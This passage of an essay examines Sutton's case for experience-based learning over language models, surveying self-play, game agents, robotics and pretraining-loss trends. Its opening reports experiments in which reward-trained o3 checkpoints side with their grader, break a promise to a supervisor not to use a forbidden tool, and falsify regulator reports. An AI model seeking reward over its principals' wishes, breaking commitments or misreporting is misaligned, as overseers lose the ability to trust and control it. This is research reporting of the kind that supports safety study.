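They first checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it wrongly found that a user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. They then applied it to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint. These were two opposite versions for every combination of three coding-style choices and the six possible pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. The shift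 towards the grader was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on everyday agentic coding.

The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
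|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it learned from the documents, so the large change came from documents in which the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

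This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a text-trained model has only learned what people would say. Ordinary next-token prediction on text taught the late checkpoint what its grader would reward, and it acted accordingly. The researchers had also checked that the documents described graders' preferences and not how AI models behave, so the model had no examples to imitate. It was using something it had read as a belief about the consequences of its actions. But the belief was false and the model had no way to find out, which is the danger Sutton sees in knowledge that a system can't check against its own experience.

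Other reward-trained models may not have changed in the same way. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Højmark and colleagues did find the effect in two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In a coding-style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. The shifts were smaller for Kimi K2.5, at 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

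Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for questions such as why reward-seeking would spread during training. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

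Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 practice attempts. If the developer divides them evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can develop over 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, that falls to ten attempts. A habit of guessing what the grader checks can develop over all 10,000 attempts in either case.

*Physics of RL* reports simulations in which reward-seeking comes to dominate, even from a very low starting frequency, if the training tasks are varied enough. For this to happen, thinking about the grader must help on average from the start and carry over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Neither condition is guaranteed. A model that can already solve its tasks honestly may gain little by guessing what the grader will reward. Arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with graders, so varied training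 should favour it too.

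## Will text-trained models be overtaken as earlier knowledge-based programs were?

Even if a language model has goals and knows a good deal about the world, a different kind of system could still overtake it. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that this usually happens to programs that rely on human knowledge. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit massive computation eventually perform best, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding their own knowledge of the subject one of the few ways to improve a program. But within a few years much more computing power becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it perform better.

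Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Most computer-chess researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, and were dismayed when IBM's Deep Blue used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models in the 1970s. Vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks later did much better without being programmed to look for these.

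Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher, but that its benefits level off and it eventually holds back progress. The breakthrough, he says, then comes from search and learning on a larger scale. He concludes that developers should build in the ability to make discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made.

Sutton told Patel that language models fit this lesson in that they use a simple, general method that improves with more computation. But they go against it by relying on huge amounts of human knowledge, and the internet holds only so much text. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as earlier knowledge-based programs were overtaken. Patel replied that language-model researchers also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, and disagree with Sutton only about whether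 to start with a language model.

### From backgammon to MuZero

Board games are Sutton's best evidence, because programs that learned them without human examples overtook programs that had learned from people. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing itself, using temporal-difference learning. The first version received only the raw position. After 300,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert play and used hand-designed features. TD-Gammon became much stronger when Tesauro gave it similar features. After 1.5 million games, version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. TD-Gammon was closer to level with the world's best players than Sutton suggested when he told Patel that it beat them.

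AlphaGo's policy network first learned from human games to predict the moves of strong players. It trained on about 30 million positions and got 57% of the moves right. A copy then practised against earlier versions of itself until it won 80% of its games against the original. A value network learned from self-play to estimate who would win. The finished program used the original network to suggest moves for its search, because it worked better there than the stronger copy. Silver's team guessed that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

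AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random weights and used no human games. Before each move, it searched 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by its network. The search produced a better set of move probabilities, $\pi$, than the network's own first guess, $p$. At the end of the game the program also knew the result, $z$, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduced this loss, apart from a small penalty on large weights:

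$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

Here $v$ is the network's prediction of the result and $a$ runs over the possible moves. If the network gave a move a probability of 30% and the search raised it to 70%, training pushes the network towards 70%, and the next search starts from a better guess. The second term has the same form as the next-token loss, but its target comes from the program's own search instead of a person's choice. (Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, used temporal-difference learning. In fact both programs' value predictions learned from final results.)

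AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. These are the main results:

| Program | Practice against itself | Match result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million games in 3 days | Beat the AlphaGo that had played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million games in 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games in 9 hours | Beat the chess program Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
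| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games in 12 hours | Won 91% of games against the shogi program Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 140 million games in 13 days | Won 61% of games against the smaller AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero needed only nine hours for chess because 5,000 of Google's AI chips played the games in parallel. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero played around 240 times as many. In Go, AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. AlphaZero beat it without using that fact, which fits Sutton's advice against building in symmetries, but AlphaZero had played almost 30 times as many games in training.

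MuZero went further in 2019 by planning without the rules, using a model it had learned of how moves would affect the game. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. But it still practised on the real games, where a perfect simulator provided the legal moves in the current position and the final result.

### What the human games contributed

Silver's team also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. It started out stronger than AlphaGo Zero and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This is good evidence that predicting people's moves and playing well are different skills. But the team didn't train the human-trained network further through self-play, so the comparison doesn't show whether human games are a bad starting point.

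AlphaGo Master is a better test because it had the same kind of network, search and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Its Elo rating was 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the 2016 AlphaGo that beat Lee and 5,185 for the larger AlphaGo Zero. So a program that started from human games achieved 1,119 of the 1,446 points that AlphaGo Zero gained over the 2016 version. The remaining 327-point lead implies that AlphaGo Zero should win about 87% of its games against Master, and it won 89 out of 100.

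Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience. The ratings suggest that most of the improvement came from better networks and algorithms. Even the last 327 rating points may not be due to dropping human games, because Master, which learned partly from human games, also used hand-designed inputs and a cruder way of estimating results. The two programs' training runs weren't matched either.

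### Testing the induction

In two of the four cases in *The Bitter Lesson*, the winning methods learned from human data. Speech recognisers learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and vision networks from photographs that people had labelled. In both fields, this data replaced knowledge that researchers had written in by hand. By that standard, language models belong with the winning methods, since they replaced programs with hand-written grammar rules.

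The evidence from chess is mixed too. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them using thousands of hand-built features, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Sutton notes that learning played little part in Deep Blue. Stockfish, AlphaZero's opponent in chess, also relied on hand-written evaluation at the time, so AlphaZero's victory is weak evidence about learning from human games.

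Backgammon and Go are the clearest cases in which self-play caught up with or overtook a strong program trained on human play. One group of researchers built AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero in succession with closely related methods, so they aren't independent confirmations. Two cases, both from board games, are weak evidence for a general law about AI.

*A Better Lesson*, a reply by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, linked Sutton's essay to a fashion among newcomers to AI for preferring learning networks and huge computing power to any specialised structure. Sutton's own account of vision is less extreme than that. He says modern networks keep convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image. People built that in because an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. So some human knowledge survived in one of his four cases, at least until 2019.

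Human knowledge also often helped, as it did with TD-Gammon. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns from self-play but uses some inputs and training targets specific to Go. It overtook an earlier open copy of AlphaZero's method with about a fiftieth of the computation, although much of that reduction came from more general improvements. In chess, Stockfish adopted a small neural network in 2020 and later dropped its hand-written evaluation, as Sutton would have predicted. But it kept a search full of hand-tuned rules, and in the following years it usually beat Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on AlphaZero.

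In Go, human games seem to have become more unnecessary than harmful. The simulator is perfect, the rules identify the winner, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. The program also gets a useful signal from the start, because even a game of random moves has a winner, whereas random typing almost never produces working software. Video games and robots are a harder test because they lack some of these advantages.

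When Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold after human-level AI, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it needn't apply to the next 70 years.

### Lock-in

Sutton also concedes that human knowledge and computation don't have to conflict. He told Patel that one can always start with human knowledge and then add the scalable method, and that this doesn't have to be bad. In practice, he said, it has always turned out badly, and he speculated that this is because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. The essay gives more detailed reasons: time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, researchers become psychologically committed, and human knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

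The first two reasons are about researchers, who can change their minds. Silver's team published a Go program trained without human games 19 months after beating Lee with one that had used them. Language-model companies also moved beyond imitation fairly quickly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The field therefore seems to have been able to add the scalable method to its human data.

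The worry about complexity applies less to pretraining than to a chess program with thousands of hand-tuned features. Someone has to revise those features as the program changes, whereas pretraining produces an ordinary neural network that developers can keep training with reward. A pretrained network might still explore too little because it has picked up human habits. Experiments can test whether this happens, and the history of AI researchers' attachment to knowledge-based programs is poor evidence for it.

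Lock-in is more plausible as a commercial problem, which is why Javed doesn't expect large AI companies to pursue methods like Oak Lab's. But investors have still funded Ineffable.

### Is human text running out?

Silver and Sutton's case for a new era also rests on their claim, made in April 2025, that progress driven by supervised learning from human data was "demonstrably slowing". One possible cause is a shortage of text. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repeated use, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use all of this text by some point between 2026 and 2032.

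The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. If the largest training sets grew 2.5-fold a year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2.3 years, in the second half of 2027. But earlier Qwen models generated some of those 36 trillion tokens, so the size of a training set no longer measures how much human text it contains.

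Developers can also get more out of the text they have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Some later collections drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to pick out the most useful text.

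Those gains may not continue. Developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so far, because strict filtering leaves a large model training on the same text dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger, messier collection. Small models probably benefit more from clean data than large ones do, so the 12-fold figure may not apply to the leading systems. Patel and Han didn't test whether synthetic data, text written by models, can make up for a shortage of human text. They see no particular reason why it couldn't, but if it can't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall.

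### The 2026 drop in pretraining loss

The most direct evidence on whether progress is slowing is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes nearly the opposite view to Sutton's. He thinks the various methods of modern AI mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. His measure, log-perplexity, is the average next-token loss over a text. The text here is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't trained on.

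According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores mean that the models gave the correct next token a (geometric) average probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the average is about 50%.

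Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and just under one at the new rate.

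Silver and Sutton had a point at the time, at least about OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. But the slowdown didn't last. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the data as confirming that pretraining never hit a wall and was merely less exciting than reinforcement learning.

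The flat stretch might be partly an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with a larger vocabulary, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose a file splits into 100 tokens with a loss of 0.90 each, for a total of 90. If the new tokenizer splits it into 95 tokens, an equally good model scores about 0.95 per token and looks worse. An uncorrected switch would hide some progress after GPT-4, but it wouldn't explain a steep fall among later models that share a tokenizer. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

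The steep part also may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, the seven-fold figure mostly reflects OpenAI catching up. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger runs.

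Pretraining also seems to account for only part of the improvement in models. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. (Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published his own company's loss curve, which also falls.) In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with public weights. Among those with equally good base models, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that better pretraining and everything after it have contributed similar amounts, though the pattern may not hold for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

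We can't tell from these losses how much of the improvement came from human text. OpenAI's curve would fall if the company found more human writing, filtered it better, trained a larger network for longer or improved its algorithms. It would also fall if OpenAI put more code into the training mix, since the test is on code. Adding programs that earlier models had written and tested would lower it too, and those programs count as experience. If AI models wrote part of the test code, training on AI-written code would help even more.

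The drop therefore shows that next-token prediction had not reached its limit by 2025, but models may still have little more to learn from human text. OpenAI could test this by training two models with its 2026 recipe and the same amount of computation, one on human text alone and one on its usual mix, and comparing their losses on new human-written text.

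## How far has learning from scratch got beyond board games?

Outside board games, an untrained agent may act for hours without any reward, it often sees only part of the situation, and a robot can break if it falls too often. Silver and Sutton list many such tasks that reinforcement learning has mastered, from Atari games to turning a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. But the amount of human help varied a lot. For example, the StarCraft II program on their list began by imitating almost a million human games.

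### Atari and the missing reward

DeepMind's DQN (2015) was the first program to learn many Atari games to about human level from the screen image and the score. But according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it still scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames. That is 39 days of play. A human expert scores 4,367, according to *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017).

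To earn its first points in Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump across to a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) estimates that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. If a reward requires $N$ particular actions in a row and the agent picks each with probability $p$, it needs roughly $(1/p)^N$ steps to reach the reward, which grows exponentially with $N$.

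Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) describe in *Agent57*, was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set. It gets around the missing reward by paying itself for novelty:

$$r_{j,t} = r^{e}_t + \beta_j\, r^{i}_t$$

Here $r^{e}_t$ is the reward from the game and $r^{i}_t$ is a bonus for observations unlike those the agent has seen earlier in the episode and in training. The agent learns 32 policies, each with its own weight $\beta_j$ on this bonus, and a controller gives more playing time to the policies that have been scoring well.

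This took 78 billion frames on the slowest game, or 41 years of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reduced that to 390 million frames, or about 75 days. The person who set the human scores had practised each game for about two hours, but already knew what ladders and keys are for. Those scores also aren't very high compared with those of the best human players, whose record on Montezuma's Revenge is 1.2 million.

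*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore, a program that remembers promising places and returns to them before exploring further, beat that record. In *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier version averaged 43,763 points, or 666,474 when its designers added their own knowledge of the game. This version returned to a place by loading a saved copy of the game, but a robot can't reload an earlier state of the real world. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* also loaded saved states to start practice at chosen points along one human playthrough, which removed most of the exploration problem.

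### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In April 2019, OpenAI Five won 2–0 against the world champions of Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five. A game involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 in Go, and much of the map is hidden. The program learned without any human games, by playing against its latest version 80% of the time and older versions the other 20%.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes other ways people helped OpenAI Five. Team members who knew the game designed a reward for winning and for signs of progress, such as gathering resources. This reward was important for successful training. Hand-written scripts bought the items, and the program could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Training also rarely restarted from random weights. When the game or the code changed, about every two weeks,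 the team transferred the trained network to the new version because retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI Five therefore had a prior, but it came from an earlier agent's experience.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, used far more human data. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to predict the actions in 971,000 games by fairly strong players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). That alone put it above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning against a large league of other versions of itself, it was above 99.8%.

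They also tested how much the human data contributed, in a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with a reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The version without human data was far weaker than the game's "very easy" opponent, which was rated 418. By the Elo formula, the version without human data would beat the full version about once in 3,000 games. Starting from imitation wasn't enough, since reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. The human data was most useful as a guide during practice. A player that has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse with aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them, so it stops building them.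 The penalty and the strategy reward kept the player from abandoning such options.

This is the best direct evidence that human data can help a reinforcement learner outside board games. It doesn't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn without human data, because the experiment stopped at 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what each agent processed in the full run, and the version without human data had no novelty bonus like Agent57's. There is also a small hint that human data narrowed AlphaStar's play, as experience-first researchers worry it will. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it didn't seem to use this ability, which Vinyals and colleagues attributed to its human prior. It still played far better with that prior than without it.

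### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft helps show what learning without human data takes, because one team used a great deal of it and another used none. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent that plays with a mouse and keyboard, as people do. To get a log, a player already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that presses it at random half the time would need an average of $2^{61}$ steps to do this, or almost four billion years at 20 steps a second.

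Researchers at OpenAI collected about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. Videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid people to play for 1,962 hours while software recorded every key, and trained a network to infer the actions from the images. The network got 90.6% of key presses right. The researchers used it to label the videos, then trained an agent to imitate them. This agent made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while skilled players made 5.44.

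Reinforcement learning then improved the agent greatly. After further imitation of videos about the early game and 1.3 million ten-minute practice episodes, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, it found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players found diamonds in 15% and made the pickaxe in 12%. An agent that began the same reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward. As with AlphaStar, it was important to penalise the agent for moving away from the imitator's behaviour, because otherwise it forgot skills learned from the videos before it needed them.

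DreamerV3 later collected diamonds without any human data. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns a world model from its own play and improves its policy on imagined sequences of 16 steps. It trained on one graphics processor for nine days, whereas pretraining OpenAI's agent took 720 of them for about as long. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps. (Hafner and colleagues put this at about 100 days of play, although at 20 steps a second it comes to 58.)

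But DreamerV3 had an easier task. It could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging objects around a menu. Blocks also broke faster, because Hafner and colleagues thought an agent that explores at random couldn't learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps. And the agent got rewards for 12 milestones people had chosen. The algorithm still mattered, since other strong methods with the same controls got as far as an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. Together, the two projects suggest that an agent can learn a long task from scratch if someone first removes the steps that random behaviour would never complete.

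One of Hafner's experiments supports Sutton's view that an agent learns mostly from what it senses and only a little from reward. DreamerV3's performance depended much more on learning to reconstruct its observations than on learning to predict reward and value. Human recordings are a natural addition for a system that learns this way, and Hafner used them in his next one, Dreamer 4 (2025). It learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and got diamonds in Minecraft using mouse and keyboard controls, after practising only inside that model.

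### Hands, drones and plasma

Physical machines can't practise for 41 years, so most of the successes come from simulators. In 2019, OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated practice to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. The training program kept varying the friction, the size of the cube and other properties, so that the real hand would seem like one more variation. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the network learned only the finger movements. The hand solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest.

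Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, beat three human champions in 15 of 25 races in 2023. The researchers first trained its policy in a simulator for less than an hour, then recorded real flights, measured the simulator's errors, and trained the policy again with those errors corrected. In 2022, DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory used a policy trained in a physics simulator to control the 19 magnetic coils that hold plasma in place in a fusion device. The policy worked on the real machine without more training, but engineers had specified the plasma shapes and the reward in detail.

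Robots now learn to walk from scratch almost routinely. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot on one graphics processor and trained a policy for walking on rough ground in about 20 minutes. In 2022, an earlier version of Dreamer trained a robot dog without a simulator. The robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in one hour of real practice, with nobody resetting it. This is the clearest exception to the rule that learning from scratch needs a simulator, though walking on a floor is a short task with frequent reward.

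Rather than learning from scratch, the leading general-purpose robots of 2026 are built on networks already trained on images and text from the internet, according to the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). This training lets them follow spoken or written instructions and handle unfamiliar objects. People then supply demonstrations, often by steering a robot remotely. Robots trained by reinforcement learning alone can be extremely dexterous, but according to the survey they don't understand language and fail when the objects or the lighting change.

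When a robot trained by imitation makes a small mistake, it can end up in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger one. Learning from experience is an obvious remedy, and companies have started to use it. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that practice with reward more than doubled the rate at which its robots completed some difficult tasks, such as making espresso. But the robots had first learned from demonstrations, and people sometimes stepped in to correct them.

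### Searching for algorithms

A computer can try out an algorithm as quickly as it can play a game, and learning from scratch has produced algorithms that people didn't have. DeepMind's 2022 program AlphaTensor looked for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* turns the search into a game for one player. The board starts as a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication task. Each move subtracts a simple array, which corresponds to one multiplication, and loses the player one point. If every number on the board reaches zero, the moves together form a correct algorithm.

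The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, for a score of −8. A method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes seven, for a score of −7. Applied twice, Strassen's method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. It learned from playing the game and from artificial examples, which its designers made by picking the moves first and adding them up to get the problem, so it needed no human solutions. AlphaDev (2023) played a similar game with processor instructions and found a way to sort three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than people had used. AlphaDev's routines are now in a widely used C++ library.

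Systems that build on human text can also make discoveries like these. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose changes to programs, found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that takes 48 scalar multiplications and also works with complex numbers.

DiscoRL learns the reinforcement learning rule itself from scratch. Junhyuk Oh, now at Ineffable, and his colleagues at DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) replaced the hand-written formula for updating an agent's weights with a second neural network. They started this network with random weights, used it to train a large population of agents in different games, and adjusted it to improve the agents' performance. The agents also had to make extra predictions with no assigned meaning, which turned out to signal events such as large rewards shortly before they happened.

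Researchers learned one learning rule, Disco57, from the 57 Atari games. They then used it unchanged to train new agents on ProcGen, games with randomised levels, and DMLab-30, 30 tasks in three-dimensional spaces. They learned a second rule, Disco103, from all three sets, 103 environments in total. They tested both rules on three games they hadn't used to learn either one: Crafter, a simple relative of Minecraft; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Overall, the discovered rules matched or beat the best hand-designed methods, and the rules improved as the researchers added more varied environments.

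This fits the bitter lesson, because computation replaced a formula that experts had refined for decades. But only the way of learning carries over to a new game, and each new agent still starts with random weights and no knowledge of the game. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that learning is more complicated when two agents learn as a team, because each one's learning changes the conditions the other has to learn in. The discovery process also takes a lot of experience. Disco57 took about 34 billion steps, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure with smaller agents in randomly generated environments and used only 225 million.

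### What the successes share

| System | Human data | Where it practised | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | None | Atari emulator | Up to 78 billion frames a game | Beat the human score on all 57 games |
| OpenAI Five | No games; hand-written reward and scripts | Dota 2 | About 45,000 years | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 games | StarCraft II | About 190 billion steps per agent, some of them reused | Above 99.8% of players |
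| OpenAI's Minecraft agent | 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 hours with recorded keys | Minecraft | About 25 years | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| DreamerV3 | None; milestones chosen by people | Minecraft with simpler controls | 100 million steps | Diamonds in every training run |
| Rubik's cube hand | No demonstrations; hand-written cube solver | Physics simulator | About 13,000 years | Solved 20–60% of cubes |
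| Swift | No demonstrations | Simulator corrected with real flights | About 120 million steps | Won 15 of 25 races against champions |
| Plasma controller | No demonstrations; detailed reward | Physics simulator | Simulated plasma only | Controlled a real fusion device |
| Robot dog (Dreamer) | No demonstrations | The real world | One hour | Stood up and walked |
| AlphaTensor | None | Exact arithmetic | No comparable figure | 47 steps instead of 49 |
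| AlphaDev | None | Processor instructions | No comparable figure | 17 instructions instead of 18 |
| DiscoRL (Disco57) | None | 57 Atari games | About 34 billion steps | A learning rule that works on new games |

Almost all of these systems practised in a simulator that was fast and accurate enough. Each had a reward that a computer could calculate, and could easily start again after a failure. Each agent learned one task or a narrow family of tasks. When a task lacked one of these conditions, people usually made up for it. For example, OpenAI's engineers added rewards to Dota 2, and the Zurich team corrected its simulator.

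Where the conditions hold, AI can often learn without human examples, but they hold for only a fairly small part of what people want AI to do. For example, a company that wants an agent to run a marketing department has no accurate simulator of its customers and can't go back and rerun a failed campaign. None of these results shows that starting from human data does harm, and it helped greatly in the two projects that compared training with and without it, AlphaStar and OpenAI's Minecraft agent.

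### One agent for each game

Patel raised a related worry of Toby Ord's with Sutton. MuZero was a general method for producing specialized agents, and DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. Ord wondered whether reward carries so little information that an agent can learn only one thing at a time.

Sutton replied that DeepMind hadn't been trying to build one agent for all the games. He thinks the idea is completely general, because a person lives in a single world in which chess and Atari are different situations. Patel asked whether reinforcement learning had ever shown as much transfer as such an agent would need. Sutton said that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere" and that current deep learning has no good automatic way to produce it. When a network does generalise well, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting it until it did.

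Ord is right about MuZero, but in 2018 other people at DeepMind trained single networks on all 57 Atari games at once, and one of these networks beat the human score on the median game. Another 2018 agent, IMPALA, learned 30 three-dimensional tasks together and did better than separate agents trained on each. These results answer the strong form of Ord's worry, because they show that a reinforcement learner can learn many tasks at once and that learning one task can help with another if the two look alike and share controls.

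Learning from scratch is still nowhere near as broad as a language model, however. The Atari agent had practised every game it played, and nothing it learned would have helped it to write an email. DreamerV3 learns a new world model for each task, and Hafner and colleagues leave a single model for many domains to future work. I expect an agent would need far more experience to discover the connections between chess, cooking and contract law through its own actions than if it could read about them.

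### Learning language from scratch

Attempts to learn language without human text have stayed very small. In 2017, DeepMind researchers put an agent in simulated rooms and rewarded it for picking up the object that a short written instruction described. With reward alone, it learned nothing in millions of episodes. It learned the task when the researchers also trained it to predict its own observations and the words of the instructions. However, the instructions came from templates that people had written.

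Other researchers let agents invent a language. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, simulated agents had to direct one another to places, and they developed a small shared vocabulary for places and actions. In a 2019 study by Chaabouni and colleagues, agents that invented their own code used the longest messages for the most common meanings, whereas people use short words for common things.

As of December 2026, no published agent appears to have learned to hold a conversation in a human language from reward alone. A simulator can score a game of Go automatically, but judging whether an agent has made itself understood in English requires someone who already knows the language. If the agent started with random output, these judges would have to review an enormous amount of nonsense before finding anything to reward.

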